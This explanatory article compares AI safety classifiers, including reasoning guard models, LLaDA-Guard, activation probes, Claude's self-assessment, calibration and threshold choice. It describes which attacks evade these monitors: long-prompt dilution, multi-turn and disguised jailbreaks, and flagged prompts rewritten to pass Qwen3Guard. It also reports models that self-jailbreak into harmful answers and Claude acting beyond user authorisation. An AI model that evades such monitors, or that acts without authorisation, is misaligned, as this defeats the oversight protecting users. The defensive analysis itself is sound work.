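Writing out its reasoning slows a guard model down. If an analysis runs to 200 tokens and the server generates 100 tokens per second, each check adds two seconds, which makes it impractical to check every batch of an answer. OpenAI acknowledges in its technical report on gpt-oss-safeguard that the model is hard to use on all of a platform's content for this reason. The company sometimes runs Safety Reasoner, the model's internal counterpart, in the background so that the user doesn't have to wait, and intervenes afterwards if the check finds a problem.

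The table compares F1 scores on two public test sets. One, ToxicChat, consists of prompts that real users sent to an open-source chatbot. The other is the moderation data that Markov and colleagues released in 2022. The figures for Llama Guard come from the Qwen Team's tests and the rest from each model's own developer.

| Guard model | Parameters | Reasons first? | ToxicChat | OpenAI moderation data |
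|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard 3 | 8 billion | no | 53.8 | 79.5 |
| Llama Guard 4 | 12 billion | no | 51.3 | 73.5 |
| Qwen3Guard, loose mode | 0.6 billion | no | 77.7 | 77.6 |
| Qwen3Guard, loose mode | 8 billion | no | 82.8 | 81.3 |
| Qwen3Guard, strict mode | 8 billion | no | 68.9 | 68.8 |
| Granite Guardian 4.1 | 8 billion | no | 78 | 83 |
| Granite Guardian 4.1 | 8 billion | yes | 74 | 82 |
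| gpt-oss-safeguard | 20 billion | yes | 79.9 | 82.9 |
| gpt-oss-safeguard | 120 billion | yes | 79.3 | 82.9 |

Differences of a few points mean little here, because each developer chose its own instructions and OpenAI applied its own policies. Neither size nor reasoning gives a clear advantage. Llama Guard 4 is larger and newer than Llama Guard 3 but scores lower on both sets. The smaller gpt-oss-safeguard does as well as the larger one, and Qwen3Guard in loose mode does about as well as either without any reasoning. But these test sets have fixed policies, so they don't measure how well gpt-oss-safeguard applies a new policy, which is the main reason to use it.

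Granite Guardian provides a cleaner comparison, because the same model can answer immediately or reason first. *Granite Guardian 4.1 8B*, IBM Research's documentation for a model released in April 2026, reports an overall F1 score of 0.79 without reasoning and 0.78 with it on safety benchmarks outside the training data. The previous version, 3.3, scored 0.81 and 0.79. On one test of rules that users write themselves, accuracy (averaged over the "yes" and "no" cases) was also higher without reasoning, at 0.726 compared with 0.705. Reasoning scored slightly higher, 0.764 to 0.760, when the model checked whether statements matched their source documents. These results cover only one company's models, but they give developers little reason to accept the delay that reasoning adds.

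Sai, Wen and Chen (2026) take the opposite view in *Robust and Efficient Guardrails with Latent Reasoning*, saying that guard models that reason significantly outperform those that don't. Their model, CoLaGuard, beats Llama Guard 3 by 8.24 F1 points, but Llama Guard 3 is a weak baseline. Qwen3Guard, which doesn't reason, beats it by about 13 points on English answers, though on a different set of benchmarks. Better training data could therefore explain CoLaGuard's lead just as well as reasoning. A fair test would be to train the same model twice on the same examples, once with the written analyses and once without.

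CoLaGuard and LR-Guard provide better evidence that a guard model can keep most of the benefit of reasoning without writing it out. CoLaGuard passes its intermediate steps along as internal numbers, much as LPG does. It matched the accuracy of GuardReasoner, a model that reasons in text, while running 12.9 times as fast. *Efficient Safety Guardrails through Latent Dual-Hypothesis Reasoning with On-Demand Trace Reconstruction* (Islam, Alam and Surdeanu, 2026) describes LR-Guard, which was trained on another model's analyses of each prompt under both a safe and an unsafe reading. LR-Guard was more accurate than that model in most tests and 19.4 times as fast when handling one request at a time. It can also produce a readable version of its reasoning on request.

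*YuFeng-XGuard* (2026), another guard model from Alibaba, can give an initial verdict at once and explain it later on request. The explanation is useful for reviewing complaints, but it may not give the real reason for the verdict, because text written after a verdict can't have influenced it. Reasoning written before the verdict is not fully reliable either, and IBM Research warns that Granite Guardian's may not be faithful.

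### Asking which label better explains the text

LLaDA-Guard, which Lek and colleagues presented in September 2026, turns the usual question round. Other guard models estimate how probable each label is, given the text. LLaDA-Guard estimates how probable the text is, given each label. Its score is

s = log p(x | c, unsafe) − log p(x | c, safe)

where x is the text to judge and c is the context. When the model checks an answer, the context is the prompt, and when it checks a prompt there is none. The model flags the text if s is greater than zero.

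The method uses a masked diffusion model, a language model that learns to fill in hidden tokens from the text on both sides instead of writing from left to right. To check a customer's message, the software puts the label "unsafe" beside it, hides about 15 percent of the tokens at random and records the probability the model assigns to the original tokens. It scales the result up to the length of the whole message, then averages over three random selections. It does the same with the label "safe".

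Suppose the ibuprofen question gets a log-probability of −41.2 with the label "unsafe" and −43.0 with the label "safe". Then s is 1.8 and the model flags the message. If harmful and harmless messages are equally common, Bayes' rule converts s into a probability of harm:

p(unsafe | x, c) = 1 / (1 + exp(−s))

For s = 1.8 this is 0.86. The rule also has theoretical support from the Neyman–Pearson lemma of 1933, which shows that no other test catches more harmful texts at the same false positive rate if the two probabilities are exactly right. LLaDA-Guard only estimates these probabilities, so the guarantee doesn't apply to it.

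Lek and colleagues tested the model on seven benchmarks kept out of its training data. Six contain both harmful and harmless texts. The seventh, PHTest, contains only harmless prompts that look dangerous, such as a question about how to kill a mosquito. In the table, the ranking score (the area under the precision-recall curve) measures how well a model ranks harmful texts above harmless ones across all thresholds.

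| Guard model | F1, average of six | Ranking score, average of six | Accuracy on PHTest |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaDA-Guard 8B | 84.91 | 92.66 | 87.92 |
| WildGuard 7B | 84.83 | 92.73 | 77.03 |
| Qwen3Guard 8B | 82.75 | 94.06 | 80.21 |
| Llama Guard 3 8B | 78.05 | 87.34 | 94.80 |

LLaDA-Guard has the best F1 score, but its lead over WildGuard is negligible, and Qwen3Guard ranks texts better. The order at the top also depends on the settings. The researchers ran Qwen3Guard only in strict mode, but with the scores the Qwen Team reports for loose mode on ToxicChat and the OpenAI data, its average would have been about 87. However, that would have given Qwen3Guard a choice the other models lacked. LLaDA-Guard's PHTest result is more impressive, because it flags far fewer harmless prompts than the two models closest to it on F1. LLaDA-Guard was also trained on only 40,000 examples, compared with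 more than a million for Qwen3Guard.

To find out whether the new question was responsible, the researchers had the same trained model predict the label directly. Its F1 score was about 4 points lower on average across five benchmarks. But they had trained the model to reconstruct text, which put direct prediction at a disadvantage. The experiment shows that the new question works better than direct prediction for LLaDA-Guard, but not that a model trained from the start to predict labels would have done worse.

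The method also identifies the words behind a flag by hiding one token at a time and measuring how far the score falls. LLaDA-Guard can then replace the most suspicious words with harmless ones. With up to five rounds of edits, Qwen3Guard accepted about 61 percent of the rewritten prompts on average, with a range from 17 percent on one benchmark to 99 percent on another. The edits can also change the user's question, as when one about causing the end of the world became one about understanding the concept of the universe. The feature looks more promising as a way to investigate false positives.

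LLaDA-Guard needs six reconstructions where an ordinary guard model needs one pass. They can run in parallel, but they still use computing power, which matters on a busy service. Its tests covered only English and only the labels "safe" and "unsafe", so its accuracy under a developer's own policy is unknown.

### Calibration

Lek and colleagues put as much weight on LLaDA-Guard's calibration as on its accuracy. A guard model is well calibrated if its confidence matches how often it is right, so about 80 percent of the verdicts it gives with 80 percent confidence should be correct. Confidence means the probability of the chosen label. If s is the model's score between 0 and 1, its confidence is s for an "unsafe" verdict and 1 − s for a "safe" one.

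The standard measure is expected calibration error, or ECE. The tester sorts the verdicts into bins by confidence, compares average confidence with accuracy in each bin, and takes a weighted average of the gaps:

ECE = Σ_m (n_m / N) × |accuracy_m − confidence_m|

where n_m is the number of verdicts in bin m and N is the total. Suppose the shop tests its guard model on 100 messages. For 60 of them the average confidence is 0.95, but only 51 verdicts are right, which is 85 percent. For the other 40 the average confidence is 0.70, and 26 are right, or 65 percent. The gaps are 0.10 and 0.05, so the ECE is 0.6 × 0.10 + 0.4 × 0.05, or 0.08.

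A low ECE doesn't make a classifier useful. If 5 percent of messages break the shop's rule, a classifier that labels every message safe with 95 percent confidence has an ECE of zero but catches no violations.

LLaDA-Guard's expected calibration error (ECE) averages 0.0875 across the seven benchmarks, the lowest of the 13 models tested. The 8-billion-parameter Qwen3Guard averages 0.1384. Llama Guard 3 averages 0.0951, close to LLaDA-Guard, and gives its verdict in one step. Some of Qwen3Guard's error probably comes from strict mode, because its ECE is highest, at 0.2688, on OpenAI's permissive moderation data. On BeaverTails, a benchmark of answers, Qwen3Guard is better calibrated than LLaDA-Guard.

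Calibration figures from different papers are hard to compare. On ToxicChat, Lek and colleagues measured an expected calibration error (ECE) of 7.7 percent for Llama Guard 3, while Liu and colleagues measured 14.5 percent. Liu and colleagues regard an ECE above 10 percent as poor, and even the best of their nine models averaged 14.4 percent on prompts and 11.4 percent on answers. The main fault was overconfidence. Llama Guard, Llama Guard 3 and WildGuard gave most of their verdicts with 90 to 100 percent confidence.

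Under jailbreak attempts, WildGuard had an F1 score of 92.8 on prompts but an ECE of 34.9 percent. Much of this calibration error must come from correct verdicts with too little confidence. With an F1 score that high, at most about 13 percent of the verdicts can be wrong, and overconfidence can't add more to the ECE than the share of wrong verdicts.

Overconfidence makes thresholds unreliable. If nearly all scores are below 0.01 or above 0.99, moving the threshold from 0.7 to 0.9 changes almost nothing. To reduce false positives, an operator has to rely on differences such as that between 0.995 and 0.999, which a slight rewording of the message may reverse. Overconfident scores also understate the error rate. The shop might automatically block messages that score above 0.95 because it expects at most five wrong flags in 100. If only 70 percent of those flags are right, 30 of every 100 messages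 it blocks will be blocked wrongly.

A threshold can also stop working when the guarded model changes. Liu and colleagues tested Llama Guard 2 on answers from ten language models, and its ECE ranged from 5.8 to 39.4 percent depending on the model. A threshold that suits the shop's current chatbot may therefore be wrong for its replacement, even if the guard model stays the same.

A developer with enough labelled examples from current traffic can avoid much of this by trying several thresholds and counting the errors at each. Only the order of the scores matters then, and Qwen3Guard orders texts well. Another remedy is temperature scaling, which divides the difference between z_unsafe and z_safe by a constant chosen on labelled examples. With a constant of 2, a score of 0.99 becomes about 0.91. Scaling doesn't change the order of the scores or which of them exceed 0.5. Liu and colleagues found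 that temperature scaling worked best for answers. For prompts they got better results from contextual calibration, which corrects a model's general bias towards one label and doesn't need labelled examples.

Calibration on a benchmark may not carry over to real traffic, where harmful messages are usually much rarer. LLaDA-Guard's conversion from s to a probability assumes that half of all messages are harmful, but in the shop only 5 percent are. Using 5 percent in Bayes' rule lowers the chance of harm for the ibuprofen question, which scored 1.8, from 86 percent to 24 percent. A message then needs a score above 2.9 to be more likely harmful than not. The shop can make this correction because its staff have counted the harmful messages. An operator who faces rare and deliberate attacks seldom knows the true share, which can change from week to week.

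## Checks that reuse the guarded model's own computation

A separate guard model has to process a conversation from the beginning, although the guarded model has just done the same. Cunningham and colleagues note that Anthropic's first Constitutional Classifiers increased computation by about 23 percent. Two newer methods avoid most of the repeated work and add very little computation. A linear probe calculates a score from numbers that the guarded model has already produced, and self-assessment prompts the guarded model to classify the conversation it has just had. However, a check that depends on the guarded model may also make the same mistakes.

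### Activations and the linear probe

A language model passes each token through a series of layers. Each layer outputs a list of numbers, often several thousand, that represents the token. These numbers are the model's activations. A token's activations depend on the tokens before it, because predicting what comes next requires context. Activations therefore carry information about what a text means as well as which words it contains.

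A linear probe is a weighted sum of these numbers, converted into a probability:

p_t = σ(W·ψ_t + b)

Here ψ_t is the list of activations at token t, W is a list of weights of the same length, and b is a constant. The sigmoid function, σ(z) = 1 / (1 + exp(−z)), turns any number into a value between 0 and 1. Training adjusts W and b but does not change the guarded model.

Suppose the running shop's chatbot had only three activations per token, and training gave the probe the weights 2, −1.5 and 0.5 and the constant −1. Two customers mention the same drug:

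| Message | Activations at "ibuprofen" | W·ψ + b | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| How much ibuprofen should I take before a race? | 1.2, 0.1, 0.8 | 1.65 | 0.84 |
| Does this belt have a pocket for ibuprofen? | 0.5, 0.8, 0.6 | −0.90 | 0.29 |

The sum for the first message is 2 × 1.2 − 1.5 × 0.1 + 0.5 × 0.8 − 1. A filter that searched for drug names would treat the two messages alike. The probe can separate them because the guarded model's activations already distinguish the message about a dose from the one about a belt, and nobody has to know what any single activation represents for this to work.

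A probe can read the activations from one layer, or from several layers joined into a longer list. Even using the longer list takes little compute. Cunningham and colleagues calculate that a probe on all 46 layers of a model with 4,096 activations per layer needs about 377,000 arithmetic operations per token. A separate classifier with 4 billion parameters, which is small for a language model, needs about 8 billion.

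Only someone with access to a model's activations can build a probe for it. If the shop rents its chatbot's model from another company and sees only the text, it has to rely on that company's probes or use a separate classifier. Switching to another model also means the probe needs new weights, because the activations are different, whereas a guard model that reads text can at least be kept.

### Learning from one label for a whole exchange

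The training data contain one label for each exchange, but a probe must score every token. Suppose two answers both begin with "Many runners take something before a long race". One continues with a recommended dose and is labelled "harmful", and the other continues with a porridge recipe and is labelled "harmless". If the training loss counts every token equally, the probe does best by giving the shared opening a 0.5 probability of being harmful, although nothing in it breaks the rule.

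Cunningham and colleagues changed the training in two ways. They first averaged the probe's scores over a sliding window of M tokens. If z_t is the score W·ψ_t + b at token t, the averaged score is

z̄_t = (1/M) × (z_t + z_(t−1) + … + z_(t−M+1))

They set M, the number of token scores averaged, to 16. Without averaging, one token with an unusually high score can get a whole answer flagged as harmful. If one token scores 10 and the fifteen before it score −2 each, the last token's score alone gives a probability of harm above 0.9999, while the average score of −1.25 gives 0.22.

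They then weighted the loss towards the tokens with the highest averaged scores:

L = Σ_t w_t × loss_t, with w_t = exp(z̄_t / τ) / Σ_s exp(z̄_s / τ)

Here loss_t is the usual penalty for a wrong probability at token t, and the constant τ, which the researchers set to 1, controls how strongly the weighting favours the highest scores.

Suppose the averaged scores at three points in an answer are −3, −2 and 3. The weights are then about 0.002, 0.007 and 0.991. If the label is "harmful", the weighted loss is only 0.07, because the harmful part scores high and the opening's low scores have little weight. With equal weights, the loss would be 1.74 and training would push the opening's scores up. If the label is "harmless", the weighted loss is 3.02, compared with 1.07 under equal weights. The heavier penalty makes sense for a check that runs during the answer, because one confident false alarm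 cuts off the rest of the answer.

In use, an exponential moving average replaces the window:

e_t = α z_t + (1 − α) e_(t−1)

The server then has to store only one number between tokens instead of the last sixteen scores. The constant α determines how quickly older scores lose weight in the average. With α = 0.5, a token that scores 10 after a long run of −2 raises the average to 4, so a single high-scoring token can still cause a flag. With α = 0.12, the same token raises the average only to about −0.6.

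### What the Anthropic experiments found

The researchers trained a probe on the activations of Claude Sonnet 4. They tested it on about 7,000 exchanges in which hired testers had tried to obtain information about chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. None of these testers had contributed to the training data. Each classifier they compared used a threshold at which it flagged 0.1 percent of WildChat, a collection of real chatbot conversations.

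The probe let fewer attacks succeed than a small separate classifier did, and it almost matched a classifier about three times as large, which the team had built from Claude Haiku 4.5. It was trained on about a quarter of the available exchanges, and adding more did not improve it. However, it flagged more harmless scientific requests than the separate classifiers did. Sharma and colleagues had already seen this weakness in their classifiers on graduate-level chemistry.

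Attacks succeeded most often when the researchers trained the probe with neither the averaging nor the weighted loss. Either one alone reduced the success rate, and the two together reduced it most. The success rate was about 1.4 percent when the probe read all layers, and higher when it read only every second or every fourth layer.

These results come from stored attacks that people had aimed at other defences. An attacker who could try prompts against the probe and see which ones it blocked might do better. The researchers also counted an attack as stopped if the probe flagged the exchange at any point, even after part of the harmful answer had appeared. They acknowledge that this may understate how often attacks succeed.

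The most useful result is that averaging the probe's score with that of the Haiku-based classifier let through fewer attacks than either did alone. Averaging the scores of the two separate classifiers brought only a modest gain, although that pair takes more compute to run. To find out why, the researchers compared how each classifier's scores ranked the jailbreak attempts. The probe and the Haiku-based classifier agreed less than the two separate classifiers did, so they were more likely to miss different attacks. The team chose the weights for each average on the same data it used for testing, which usually makes results look better than they are. The effect here is probably small, because giving the probe and the Haiku-based classifier equal weight worked nearly as well.

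Cunningham and colleagues conclude that the probe uses information that the separate classifiers lack. This is likely, but the information may not necessarily come from reading activations as such. The probe draws on Sonnet 4, while the team built the separate classifiers from other models, so some of the difference may come from using another model. A separate classifier built from Sonnet 4 might complement the other two as well as the probe does. It would need far more compute, so the probe would still be more practical under either explanation.

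### Short training texts and million-token prompts

The Anthropic tests cut exchanges off at 20,000 tokens, so they could not reveal a problem that Google DeepMind found with much longer ones. In *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026) trained probes to detect requests for help with cyberattacks among prompts to Gemini 2.5 Flash. These requests are difficult for any classifier to identify, because a request to break into someone else's system looks much like a request to test one's own.

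The attack prompts used for training had fewer than 10,000 tokens, but Gemini accepts about a million. For the long tests, the researchers surrounded harmful and harmless requests with large amounts of ordinary code. The harmless long prompts averaged more than 900,000 tokens. The table gives some of the results, with each probe's threshold chosen on short prompts. The last two rows are for a probe that was trained on long prompts and for Gemini 2.5 Flash itself, instructed to act as a separate classifier.

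| Classifier | Short attacks missed | Long attacks missed | Long harmless prompts flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear probe, average of all tokens | 13.69% | 99.13% | 0.5% |
| Linear probe, highest running average | 11.37% | 1.73% | 13.55% |
| Attention probe | 9.98% | 87.88% | 0.0% |
| MultiMax probe | 15.31% | 0.4% | 7.76% |
| Rolling-window attention probe | 8.58% | 3.03% | 1.23% |
| AlphaEvolve probe | 9.74% | 4.76% | 1.72% |
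| Attention probe trained on long prompts | 9.40% | 1.34% | 1.17% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash with instructions | 8.58% | 6.06% | 0.7% |

The simplest probe missed nearly every long attack because it averages the scores of all tokens. Suppose the 100 tokens of a harmful request score 5 each and harmless tokens score −2. In a prompt of 200 tokens, half of them harmful, the average is 1.5 and the probe flags the prompt. In a prompt of 900,000 tokens, the same request raises the average only from −2 to −1.999.

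An attention probe instead takes a weighted average, with weights computed from the activations so that more informative tokens count for more. This was not enough either. If each harmful token in the example had 1,000 times the weight of a harmless one, the 900,000 harmless tokens would still have about 90 percent of the total weight, and the average would be about −1.3.

Taking the highest score instead of an average prevents this dilution. The MultiMax probe uses several sets of weights, takes the highest token score from each, and adds these scores together. However, a longer text is more likely to contain a token that scores high by chance. If each harmless token independently had a one-in-a-million chance of setting off a false alarm, a 500-token message would set one off about once in 2,000 times and a 900,000-token prompt about 59 percent of the time. One version of MultiMax with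 twenty sets of weights caught every long attack but also flagged 82 percent of the harmless long prompts.

The design that the researchers selected for further work combines the two ideas by computing a weighted average within every window of ten tokens and taking the highest. Harmless text elsewhere can't lower the score of a short harmful passage, and a single stray token is less likely to cause a flag. The researchers also used AlphaEvolve, a Google system that uses a language model to repeatedly rewrite a program and keeps the versions that score best. It tried about 2,500 probe designs, and the two that the researchers examined closely were both similar to MultiMax.

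Training an attention probe directly on long prompts worked slightly better than either, but cost 22 times as much because the activations no longer fitted in the processors' memory. For most developers, a better design is the cheaper remedy. The choice of design also matters much more than the random starting point for training. When the researchers trained each design from 100 random starting points, picking the best start reduced the overall error by 0.8 percentage points on average, while moving from the simplest design to the best one reduced it by 3.9.

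Kramár and colleagues' linear probe with a running average did badly on the long prompts in the table, and it also flagged 75 percent of harmless multi-turn conversations about security. It resembles the probe in Constitutional Classifiers++, but these results are only weak evidence against Anthropic's version, because the two were trained differently. Kramár and colleagues trained their probe on plain averages and switched to the running average, with α = 0.5, after training. Cunningham and colleagues trained Anthropic's probe with smoothed scores and a loss that penalises isolated false alarms. However, they did not test it on prompts of this length, so we cannot assume it would work well on them.

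Kramár and colleagues summarise each classifier in one weighted error, in which wrongly flagging ordinary traffic counts ten times as much as missing an attack. Their selected probe had an error of 2.64 percent, compared with 2.04 for Gemini 2.5 Flash, 2.21 for the larger Gemini 2.5 Pro and 3.71 for the smaller Flash-Lite. On these figures the probe beat only Flash-Lite, although Kramár and colleagues say in places that their probes beat the language models. They also call the results "comparable", which is fairer, and the margins of error are wide. That is still impressive for a check that costs less than a ten-thousandth as much. However, the single figure can obscure serious failures. The attention probe that missed 88 percent of long attacks had an error of 3.53 percent, lower than Flash-Lite's.

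The improvement for long prompts did not carry over to every other kind of new case. The selected probe missed 2.41 percent of attacks disguised with published jailbreaks, compared with 8.74 percent for Flash. But it missed 26 percent of attacks that developed over several turns, compared with 14 percent for Flash, and 42 percent of attacks that another language model had disguised, compared with 21 percent for Flash. The researchers succeeded with long prompts partly because they knew that length was the problem and could design for it. Google now uses misuse probes in its public Gemini services, but the researchers acknowledge that their techniques do little against attackers who adapt.

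### Asking the model about the conversation it has just had

Self-assessment uses the guarded model's own words instead of its activations. *Scaling Misuse Detection with Self-Assessment* (Zhang, Xia and colleagues, 2026) describes how Anthropic applies it to Claude. After each response, the software adds a short instruction to reflect on the safety of the conversation. Claude then states whether the conversation involves a potentially harmful request, what kind of harm it involves, how urgently a person should review it and whether Claude refused. It also gives a one-sentence reason.

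The method adds little computation because the server still holds the computations for the whole conversation, so Claude only has to process the instruction and write a brief reply. 凤凰网's *每条聊天记录都要秘密过审！Anthropic自曝新动作，Claude已开始全天候暗中监视用户* (2026), a Chinese news report on the system, puts the extra computation at less than 2 percent. Users see neither the instruction nor the assessment, and the software keeps both out of the rest of the conversation.

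Anthropic trained Claude for the task in two stages, according to 凤凰网. It first gave a stronger model, Claude Mythos Preview, the full safety rules and had it write example assessments. Claude then trained on these, with the loss calculated only on the assessment so that it did not learn to imitate the harmful conversations. In the second stage, reinforcement learning rewarded Claude for using the right format, flagging correctly, naming the right category and subcategory, reporting refusals accurately and giving a priority close to Mythos Preview's.

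On Claude Fable 5, self-assessment flagged 78 percent of the conversations that a stronger classifier had flagged as potentially harmful, and 94 percent of the high-priority ones, at a false positive rate of 1 percent. The stronger classifier was a language model given written instructions, and it also makes mistakes, so the 78 percent measures agreement with that classifier, not the share of harmful conversations that Claude caught.

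Agreement with the stronger classifier could differ greatly from true recall. Suppose 10,000 conversations include 100 harmful ones, and the stronger classifier flags 80 of these along with 10 harmless ones. If self-assessment flags 70 of those 90, it agrees on 78 percent of them. Its true recall could be as low as 60 percent, if it repeated all 10 false alarms and caught none of the 20 harmful conversations that the stronger classifier missed. It could be as high as 90 percent, if it repeated no false alarms and caught all 20, but the test would then count those 20 correct flags as false positives.

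Agreement may also come partly from imitation. Claude learned the task from a stronger model. If the reference classifier gives similar results to that model, a systematic error shared by all three will not lower the score.

The cases Anthropic found in real traffic don't depend on the yardstick, so they don't have this weakness. Zhang and colleagues report that since June self-assessment has revealed large-scale misuse that other methods had not identified. According to 凤凰网, one customer using Claude through Anthropic's programming interface accounted for more than 100,000 serious violations involving child abuse, which Anthropic reported to the US National Center for Missing & Exploited Children. In September the system led Anthropic to a group using Claude Code, its programming agent, to automate scams in which criminals win a victim's trust before taking their money. The system also recorded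 cases in which Claude, acting as an agent, had done things the user had not authorised.

These discoveries are the strongest evidence for self-assessment. They show that the older controls had large gaps and that self-assessment covers some of them. But they can't be used to measure how much misuse it still misses, because nobody has a list of the cases that every method overlooked.

凤凰网 reports an experiment on new kinds of harm, in which Anthropic removed all examples of either cyberattacks or financial fraud from the training data and then tested Claude on the missing category. Recall hardly fell, and for fraud it stayed at 80 to 90 percent or higher. This suggests that Claude draws on a general understanding of harm, which a classifier trained only on a fixed list of categories has less of. But fraud is hardly new to a model trained on much of the internet, so the experiment is weaker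 evidence about harms that people have not yet written about.

In the other experiment, recall at a 1 percent false positive rate rose from about 16 percent for the smallest of four models to 96 percent for the largest. This supports Zhang and colleagues' claim that the assessments improve as the models do, but it also means the method would be of little use on a small, cheap model like the one a running shop might choose. The 96 percent and Fable 5's 78 percent probably come from different tests, so it would be wrong to compare them.

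### Whether shared computation means shared errors

The main objection to self-assessment, set out by O'Shei (2026) in *Claude self-assessment trades independence for context*, is that the same weights review an exchange immediately after a jailbreak has worked on them. If the attacker's framing still holds, Claude may judge its answer harmless, as it did while writing it. A separate moderation model may be less capable, but the jailbreak has not already worked on it.

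The separation that O'Shei values is only partial, because an exchange classifier also reads the attacker's prompt, and developers often build a guard model from a model related to the one it guards. Still, a separate classifier has only one task, and it did not write the harmful answer that it has to recognise.

The value of self-assessment as a second check depends on how often it catches the model's failures, which an average over all conversations can hide. The 78 percent figure combines conversations in which Claude refused with those in which it complied. Suppose the stronger classifier flags 100 conversations, and Claude refused in 70 and complied in 30. If self-assessment flags 63 of the refusals but only 15 of the others, the total is still 78, but it has missed half of the conversations where a second check was needed.

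One experiment comes closer to measuring this. When Anthropic used self-assessment to block attacks as they happened, 凤凰网 reports, the attackers' success rate fell only from 79 to 54 percent, so about 68 percent of the attacks that would have succeeded without the check still succeeded with it. This seems a poor result for self-assessment, but it doesn't show how much of the failure comes from sharing the model. The attackers could see what the system blocked and try again, which also helps them get past separate classifiers. Separating the two effects would require testing the same attackers against a separate classifier.

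Anthropic responds by keeping the results of self-assessment hidden from attackers. The system groups flags by organisation every night and passes accounts with repeated high-priority flags to staff. Attackers get no feedback to help them improve their prompts, and someone who misuses the model at scale has to avoid detection across many conversations. This is a good defence against campaigns like the ones Anthropic found, but it does not help when a single answer would do serious damage, because the user has read the answer before staff review the account.

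There is also some evidence that a model can comply with a request while recognising it as harmful. Schneier (2026), in *Research on Models Engaging in Genie-Like Behavior*, quotes the abstract of a paper on "self-jailbreaking". The paper found that, after training on harmless mathematics or programming problems, several openly available reasoning models reasoned their way into answering harmful requests. A model might, for example, assume without evidence that someone asking how to steal credit card details was a security professional. The models were aware that the requests were harmful, and a later check might be able to detect that awareness. But once a model had found an excuse to answer, it appeared to regard the request as less harmful, which is what O'Shei fears. Including a small amount of safety reasoning in the training data prevented the behaviour. Training Claude specifically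 to assess conversations may have a similar benefit, though the paper did not test that.

Probes face a milder version of the objection. A probe needs the guarded model to represent the meaning of a text, but not to refuse the request, so it can work even when the model wrongly answers. To answer a request written in cipher, the model has to decode it, so the meaning should be present in the activations even if a separate classifier cannot decode the text. Kramár and colleagues cite earlier work in which probes did better than language models against such attacks. The finding that Anthropic's probe and its separate classifier tended to miss different attacks is consistent with this, but it compares the probe with another classifier and does not measure whether the probe fails more often when the guarded model does.

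An experiment could test the objection to self-assessment. Researchers could collect successful jailbreaks and have the same model judge each one twice, once straight after its answer and once from a transcript in a fresh conversation, where the attacker's instructions no longer apply. If the model caught many more in the fresh conversation, the attacker's framing would be the cause. If it missed the same ones both times, the cause would be missing knowledge or the way the model's teacher judged such cases, and a fresh conversation would not help.

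A check's independence from the model matters most when the model itself may be misbehaving. Self-assessment caught Claude taking unauthorised actions, but a model that had learned to deceive its users could also lie in its assessment. A probe does not rely on what the model writes, and Kramár and colleagues mention research in which probes detected an intention to deceive. A probe trained on harmful requests from users might not detect this. O'Shei expects companies to combine self-assessment with fixed controls that the model "cannot talk itself out of".

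## Thresholds, cascades and what happens after a flag

A score from a guard model, a probe or a self-assessment has no effect until an operator decides which scores count as flags and what the software does next. Both decisions depend on how rare harmful exchanges are, because when such exchanges are very rare, most flags can be wrong even if the classifier is almost always right.

### Why most flags are false alarms

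If a hypothetical service handles 10 million exchanges, 100 of them harmful, a classifier with 95 percent recall catches 95 of the harmful ones. With a false positive rate of 0.38 percent, it also flags about 38,000 harmless exchanges. With a rate of 0.05 percent, it flags about 5,000.

The share of flags that are correct is called precision:

precision = r × h / (r × h + f × (1 − h))

Here r is recall, f is the false positive rate and h is the share of exchanges that are harmful. The invented service has a precision of about 0.25 percent at the higher false positive rate and 1.9 percent at the lower one. Better recall would hardly help, since catching all 100 harmful exchanges would raise precision at the lower rate only to 2 percent. For half of the flags to be correct, the classifier would have to wrongly flag only about one in 105,000 harmless exchanges.

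Precision also depends on how much of the traffic is harmful. If 10,000 of the 10 million exchanges were harmful, about two thirds of the same classifier's flags would be correct at a false positive rate of 0.05 percent. For the same reason, precision on a benchmark where half the texts are harmful overstates precision in real use.

A classifier with low precision can still be useful. In the example, there are 400 false alarms for each harmful exchange caught at the higher rate and 53 at the lower one. Even 400 may be acceptable if a flag only triggers a second check, but 53 would be far too many if every flag closed a customer's account.

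### Where to put the threshold

Lowering the threshold catches more harmful exchanges, but each additional catch tends to bring more false alarms than the one before. The next table continues the invented example with three thresholds for one classifier.

| Threshold | Harmful exchanges caught | False alarms | Extra false alarms per extra catch |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 80 | 1,000 | – |
| 0.7 | 95 | 5,000 | 267 |
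| 0.4 | 98 | 38,000 | 11,000 |

An operator who considers a miss 1,000 times as bad as a false alarm should move from 0.9 to 0.7 but no further. If a miss is 100,000 times as bad, 0.4 is the best of the three. For a well-calibrated score p, the general rule is to flag an exchange when

p > 1 / (1 + m)

where m is the number of false alarms that would be as bad as one miss. If m is 9, the threshold is 0.1. If m is a million, it is about one in a million. The formula is unreliable at such extremes, because guard models' scores are seldom well calibrated there.

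*No Free Lunch With Guardrails* (Kumar, Birur and colleagues, 2025) compared filters that developers can buy, download or build by instructing a general-purpose model. The researchers work at Enkrypt AI, which sells one of the filters. The table gives some of the filters' F1 scores, which range from 0 to 1. A high score on PHTest, a set of harmless prompts that look dangerous, means few false positives. A high score on WildJailbreak, a set of jailbreak attempts, means the filter recognised most attacks.

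| Filter | PHTest | WildJailbreak | Seconds per check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Azure Content Safety | 1.000 | 0.162 | 0.07 |
| Llama Guard | 0.971 | 0.636 | 1.0–1.5 |
| NeMo Guardrails | 0.928 | 0.917 | 0.7–1.0 |
| Enkrypt AI | 0.920 | 0.843 | 0.05 |
| GPT-4o, simple instructions | 0.975 | 0.819 | 1.0 |
| GPT-4o, detailed instructions | 0.962 | 0.909 | 1.3–1.5 |
| Mistral Large, simple instructions | 0.951 | 0.782 | 1.3 |
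| Mistral Large, detailed instructions | 0.882 | 0.929 | 1.6–1.8 |
| Mistral Large, reasoning first | 0.825 | 0.842 | 8.7–8.9 |

Azure's filter flagged nothing on PHTest, which contains only harmless prompts, but it also missed most of the jailbreaks. Mistral Large shows the same trade-off within a single model, since detailed instructions made it better at recognising attacks but worse at letting harmless prompts through. Its F1 scores make the second effect look small. If the researchers used the usual formula, a filter that allows a share a of the prompts in a harmless set has an F1 score of 2a / (1 + a). Mistral's scores would then mean that its false positive rate on PHTest rose from about 9 to 21 percent.

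Amazon's Bedrock Guardrails scored 0.112 on a popular collection of harmless ready-made prompts, which by the same formula would mean it blocked about 94 percent of them. Many of these prompts tell a chatbot to play a role, which is also a common way to begin a jailbreak, so the filter may have reacted to the role-play format.

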